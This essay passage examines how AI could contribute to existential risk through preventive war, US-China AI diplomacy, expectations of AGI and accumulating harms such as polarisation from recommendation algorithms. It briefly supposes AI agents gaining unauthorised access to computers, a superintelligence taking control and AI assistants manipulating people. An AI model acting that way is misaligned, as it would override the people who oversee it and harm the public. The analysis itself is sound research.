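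Even in 1914, a shift in power was probably only part of the reason for war. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but was not its only cause.

Armed forces also tend to adopt new technology slowly, which favours peace in the model. Britain first used tanks in 1916, but armies took more than two decades to learn to combine them effectively with aircraft, infantry and radio. Germany defeated France in 1940 even though France had at least as many tanks. Ukraine and Russia have adopted drones much faster, but they were already at war. A peacetime military has to change its training, procurement rules and career structure before better software makes much difference to its chance of winning.

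Leaders have also reacted to shifts in power that were not happening. In the late 1950s, some American estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, US intelligence estimated that it had no more than 25, fewer than the United States had. The supposed "missile gap" had helped to justify a large American build-up. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

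These mistakes suggest that openness would help. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, summarises the argument of the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that military investments lead to preventive war only when rivals cannot fully observe them. If B could see A starting a dangerous project, B could threaten to attack before it was finished, which would deter A from starting. But AI is hard to observe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which programs it runs.

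In the race model, though, the same openness could tempt the leader to cut back on safety, depending on what rivals reveal. Evidence that a country has not begun a military project should reassure others, but a leader that learns a rival is only a month behind has a reason to hurry.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Contacts became more frequent in 2026, when President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

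At their September meeting, the U.S. and China agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily limited to superhuman systems. The Chinese statement in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" instead. Both governments also promised a channel for reporting incidents.

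In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suspected that September's limited results were close to the most the relationship could support.

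Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency's account was vaguer. In the version quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

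Even under Bessent's wording, a general who approved a campaign and then released thousands of autonomous drones might be in compliance, and neither account mentions any way to verify compliance. Trump also used the trip to oppose global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that he and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

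An incident channel could prevent a war that began with a misunderstanding, such as one government mistaking the other's runaway agent for a deliberate attack. It would do little about a shift in power, which is more directly affected by American limits on chip exports, tightened by the Commerce Department three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If China is catching up, the limits slow the shift and give the United States less reason to fear decline. If the United States is pulling ahead, they speed up the shift and give China more reason to fear its own decline. In Fearon's model, a rising country can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own strength or transferring some of it, as European powers once did by letting rivals gain territory in compensation. Neither government has shown much interest in doing this with AI.

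Other evidence suggests that the rivalry is manageable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, though bitter enemies, agreed to limit their missile defences so that each could still retaliate. Both understood that a successful defence might tempt its owner to attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the treaty to show that rivals can cooperate when they recognise a shared danger. It worked partly because missile-defence sites are large and easy to see, unlike AI software. McGuire thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. That may make preventive war slightly less likely, since neither side may expect to fall far behind, but close competition also gives both a strong reason to cut precautions.

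### How much depends on the expectation of AGI

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It gives a personal estimate of more than 50% that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which nobody could hold that country to earlier promises. The essay suggests that the country might outgrow the rest of the world economically, invent new weapons or undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

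A country would need AI that could replace most workers to outgrow the rest of the world, and AI that could replace most researchers to invent new technology rapidly. Of the three strategies, only undermining a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons might be possible with narrow AI, and it would require much better sensors as well as software.

Most narrow military AI has smaller effects. Terminal guidance made Ukrainian drones several times more likely to hit their targets, but it did not win the war, partly because Russia adopted similar technology. Narrow systems can shift the balance of power more between small countries. In 2020, drones, some of which could home in on radar by themselves, helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia in 44 days. The war killed about 7,000 people, which was terrible for both countries but far from a global catastrophe.

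The expectation of AGI provides much of the motive for a preventive war between nuclear powers. A government that believed its rival was a year from superintelligence might attack the rival's data centres even if the project was going to fail, just as the United States acted on false beliefs about Iraq. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that countries deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects. Sabotage would do much less damage than a war, but the target might retaliate, and if its military also used the computers, it could mistake the sabotage for the start of a larger attack.

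If such a conflict became nuclear, its scale and the chances of recovery would be the same as in any other nuclear war. Nuclear powers were rivals for decades before modern AI. AI gives them a new reason to fear falling behind and less time to decide how to respond.

A country could also win without a nuclear war and then use its lead to prevent any rival from ever recovering. That might be an existential catastrophe, but as with a tyranny enforced by drones, narrow AI weapons alone would not be enough to sustain it. Governing the world for centuries means dealing with rebellions, new inventions and quarrels among the rulers, and that would probably require general AI.

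## Harms that accumulate without a single decisive event

Most of the scenarios so far centre on a single disaster, such as a war, a pandemic or a seizure of power. AI might also contribute to an existential catastrophe through many smaller harms that leave society less able to survive the next shock. Existing systems cause some of these harms, so if this argument is right, narrow AI could increase existential risk even if no narrow system could end humanity by itself.

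### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Research on existential risk concentrates too much on events that could kill everyone directly, according to Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. They borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do damage, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between the two, such as a city's position on a fault line. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed at least 100,000 people in Haiti. Six weeks later, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy but killed around 500 people. Chile had much stronger buildings, and its earthquake began off the coast, while Haiti's began close to the capital.

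Nobody can calculate existential risk with this formula, because its three factors have no agreed units. But it shows that a minor hazard can cause a disaster where vulnerability and exposure are high. Liu and colleagues accept that some hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth uninhabitable, would be so large that preparation would hardly matter.

People can create vulnerabilities by failing to build a defence, for example against asteroids, or by coming to depend on something fragile, such as a few staple crops. They may also keep a weakness on purpose, as an intelligence service does when it finds a flaw in widely used software and leaves it unrepaired so that it can attack rivals.

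Narrow AI can make a society more or less vulnerable. Better surveillance could help police find someone preparing a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. Liu and colleagues add that unemployment, cyberattacks and automated propaganda could make people so distrustful that governments pass rushed laws or stop cooperating on other dangers.

### Routes that do not assume AGI

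*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces such effects in more detail. Its diagram links current and near-term AI to six sources of existential risk: nuclear weapons, pandemics, environmental damage, natural disasters, unaligned AGI and permanent repressive regimes. The links run through AI's effects on social media, on cybersecurity and on states' relations with each other, with companies and with citizens. Some also pass through two general risk factors, bad political decisions and diverted resources, which make any danger harder to deal with.

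| Mechanism | Where it starts | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Relations between states | Unaligned AGI, diverted resources |
| War between great powers | Relations between states | Nuclear and biological risk |
| Malicious use | AI itself | Biological risk, disinformation on social media |
| Emissions from training | AI itself | Environmental risk |
| Surveillance | Relations between states and citizens | Permanent repressive regimes |
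| Lobbying and regulation | Relations between states and companies | Political decisions |
| Changes in collective behaviour | Social media | Political decisions, biological and environmental risk |

Cybersecurity has no row because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think it matters mainly through its effect on relations between states. One of the routes through social media, with a pandemic as the final danger, runs like this:

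1. Social media companies sell advertising, so they train algorithms to recommend posts that keep people's attention.
2. Posts that make people angry hold attention well, so the algorithms recommend more of them.
3. Users become more hostile to people who support the other party.
4. Politicians reflect this hostility and refuse to compromise.
5. The legislature fails to pass laws that would prepare the country for a pandemic.
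6. A severe pandemic arrives and does more damage than it would have done if the laws had passed.

This route involves only one kind of AI, a program with the narrow task of predicting which posts people will respond to. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use "near-term" for any AI that exists or that developers have a clear path to building, which by 2026 includes general-purpose agents as well as narrow systems.

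The diagram also doesn't show how large its effects are. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that relations between states may deserve the most research, because they affect five of the six sources, but they call such comparisons speculative. For the emissions arrow, they cite an estimate that training one language model released 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so it would take more than a million such models to add 1%. Training runs have grown enormously since then, but the arrow would look the same whether AI's contribution was trivial or large. The paper also largely leaves out AI's benefits, so it can't show whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall.

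### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh combines such harms into a single hypothesis of accumulative catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. In a decisive catastrophe, by contrast, one event, such as a superintelligence taking control, ends humanity or its prospects. Accumulative catastrophe also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence without a collapse.

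Her illustration is set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost everything people do. Personalised propaganda and fake evidence have made it nearly impossible for people to agree on facts. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves and trust officials less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs.

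In this scenario, a cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. Years of disinformation make it hard for governments to restore order, and faults in the AI systems that support hospitals and communications worsen the crisis. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Narrow programs could do much of the surveillance and trading in this story, but the assistants and agents that manipulate people would probably be general. The story explains how a blackout could escalate more convincingly than why the survivors could never rebuild. By the end, countries are fighting major wars, which could cause most of the damage and would be dangerous even without the earlier harms.

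Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is also evidence that connections help with recovery. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks, companies produced vaccines in less than a year, and world economic output passed its pre-pandemic level in 2021.

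### What systems analysis adds

Kasirzadeh bases the hypothesis on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. An analyst asks where a disturbance begins, how it spreads, whether other parts amplify it, and whether the whole system changes abruptly past some threshold. In her account, a superintelligence would be one source of disturbance with access to almost everything. Accumulative harms would come from many sources, each affecting only part of the economy, politics or the military, and would become dangerous by combining.

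Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100, and it needs at least 60 to survive a certain shock. Five harms each reduce resilience by 10. Any one of them alone would leave resilience at 90, so someone who studied only that harm would correctly conclude that it didn't threaten survival. All five together would leave 50, and the society would collapse when the shock came. If each harm made the next one 20% worse, four would be enough, because they would leave resilience at about 46 instead of 60.

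The example shows what assessments of one harm at a time can miss. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Her hypothesis also gives researchers in AI ethics and AI safety, who mostly ignore each other's work, a reason to cooperate.

But the numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure a society's resilience or where the threshold is. Kasirzadeh proposes using computer simulations to develop the hypothesis. These could show whether it is coherent, but if their designers assume that harms amplify each other, the simulations will tend to produce a collapse because of that assumption.

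Real shocks would be a better test. If AI-related harms are weakening society, then as those harms increase, recovery from similar blackouts, cyberattacks or market crashes should take longer, and failures should spread further into other sectors. The hypothesis would be supported if this happened in the countries with the most AI-related harm but not in otherwise similar countries. Steady or faster recovery would count against it. Without such predictions, the hypothesis would be almost impossible to refute, because its supporters could always say that the harms had not yet reached the threshold.

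### Recommendation algorithms and political polarisation

Researchers can test some individual links now, and the effect of recommendation algorithms on polarisation is unusually well studied. Most experiments measure affective polarisation, which is hostility toward the other party's supporters. Participants typically rate their feelings about each party from 0 to 100, and researchers calculate the gap between the two ratings.

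Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. In four separate experiments, they put posts in chronological order, limited reshared posts, showed less from politically like-minded sources, or removed political advertising. The test of like-minded sources had more than 23,000 participants and cut such content by about a third. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects on polarisation and other political attitudes as null in all four experiments.

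Those results seemed to show that the algorithms were not to blame, but as Nature Asia points out, they left open whether years of earlier exposure had already changed people's views. A 2023 experiment on X suggests that this earlier exposure matters. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

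Switching the algorithm off had little effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them once it was off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss the algorithm's earlier influence. The algorithm changed opinions on current issues, but the experiment found no detectable effect on which party people supported or, according to Stray and colleagues, on affective polarisation.

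Other researchers have used browser extensions to change feeds without the platforms' help. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment on X that moved hostile political posts up or down the feed. According to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), moving them up increased affective polarisation and moving them down reduced it. The same paper also reports its own controlled experiment, in which rewarding engagement and personalising rankings together made audiences more polarised.

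Stray and colleagues ran the largest and longest of the browser experiments. From September 2024 to February 2025, they tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 participants. One ranked compassionate or well-reasoned posts higher and insulting ones lower, and another added news from reliable sources.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation |
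|---|---|---|
| Meta platforms, 2020 | Four separate changes | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic or chronological feed, seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Less hostile content, ten days | Gap fell by 2.1 points |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new algorithms, up to six months | Gap fell by 1.5 points |

Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, or roughly 24 points in total. A reduction of 1.5 points reverses two and a half years of that growth, or about 6% of the total. A larger reduction may be possible, because the extension could not change what people saw on their phones. If a platform changed its algorithm for everyone, politicians and journalists might also start writing less hostile posts.

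Even if a better algorithm reduces hostility, that does not show that the existing one caused it. Adding reliable news might have helped whatever the original feed contained. Stray and colleagues also found no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy with the other side, though trust in other people rose slightly. They acknowledge that some political scientists find little evidence that affective polarisation weakens support for democracy. None of these experiments measured whether politicians became less willing to compromise, so the later steps of the route to a pandemic remain untested.

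### Objections to counting indirect harms

Uncertainty compounds along a long causal chain. If each of the six steps from advertising to a worse pandemic had a 50% chance of being true, given the steps before it, the whole route would have less than a 2% chance of being true. If there were ten independent routes with those odds, the chance that at least one was real would rise to about 15%. But the routes in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram are not independent, since several depend on the same claims about social media or rivalry between states.

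Societies also repair damage. In the example with a resilience of 100, if people repaired eight of every ten points lost, the five harms would leave resilience at 90 instead of 50. After the Flash Crash, US regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares, which made one kind of failure less likely to happen again. Accumulation is therefore a problem only if harm arrives faster than people can repair it. Some harms, however, damage the means of repair. A government that citizens distrust will find it harder to pass reforms, and people who fear surveillance may not report what has gone wrong.

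AI may also be only a minor cause. American polarisation was growing before social media existed, and politicians, television and economic change are all possible other causes. If AI contributed a tenth of the growth, removing its contribution would leave the other nine-tenths.

The category of existential risk factors could also include almost anything, since a banking crisis, an unpopular tax or a bad school can reduce trust in government or leave people less able to judge evidence. A useful claim about a risk factor should name the catastrophe that the factor makes more likely, explain how, and estimate at least roughly by how much. Most of the routes in the diagram meet the first two conditions but not the third.

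A risk factor can deserve attention even if its effect is small. Suppose a pandemic has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity this century, a preparedness law would cut that risk by a fifth, and polarisation caused by algorithms makes the law 5 percentage points less likely to pass. The algorithms would then add 0.1% × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in 100,000, to the risk of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. The probabilities are invented, and Müller and Spielkamp criticised this method of multiplying guesses by huge numbers of lives. But the calculation shows that a factor can matter even when it is far from sufficient to cause a catastrophe.

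Reducing polarisation or securing power grids would have benefits even if no existential catastrophe ever threatened. That makes the work easier to justify, but doesn't show that the work is the best way to prevent extinction. Liu and colleagues add that attempts to reduce one vulnerability can create another. For example, a government that monitored everyone's messages to fight disinformation would be building a surveillance system that a future dictator could use.

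### Narrow AI, scale and recovery

Narrow systems can recommend posts, recognise faces and trade shares, so many of the individual harms don't require general AI. These harms grow large because billions of people use a few platforms and depend on connected services. In most of the routes to catastrophe, though, a separate disaster, such as a war or a pandemic, would cause the deaths and create the obstacles to recovery. Accumulated harm would contribute mainly by making that disaster more likely or the response to it worse.

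Surveillance could contribute to permanent repression without any separate disaster. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and nearly 190,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 people. The regime fell that year anyway. Software that recognises faces and sorts through messages could let a government watch far more people without recruiting informers. But the Stasi already knew a great deal about its opponents, and the government lost power because the Soviet Union would not send troops to save it and its own forces did not fire on the crowds. Better surveillance might still have helped it arrest the organisers before the crowds formed.
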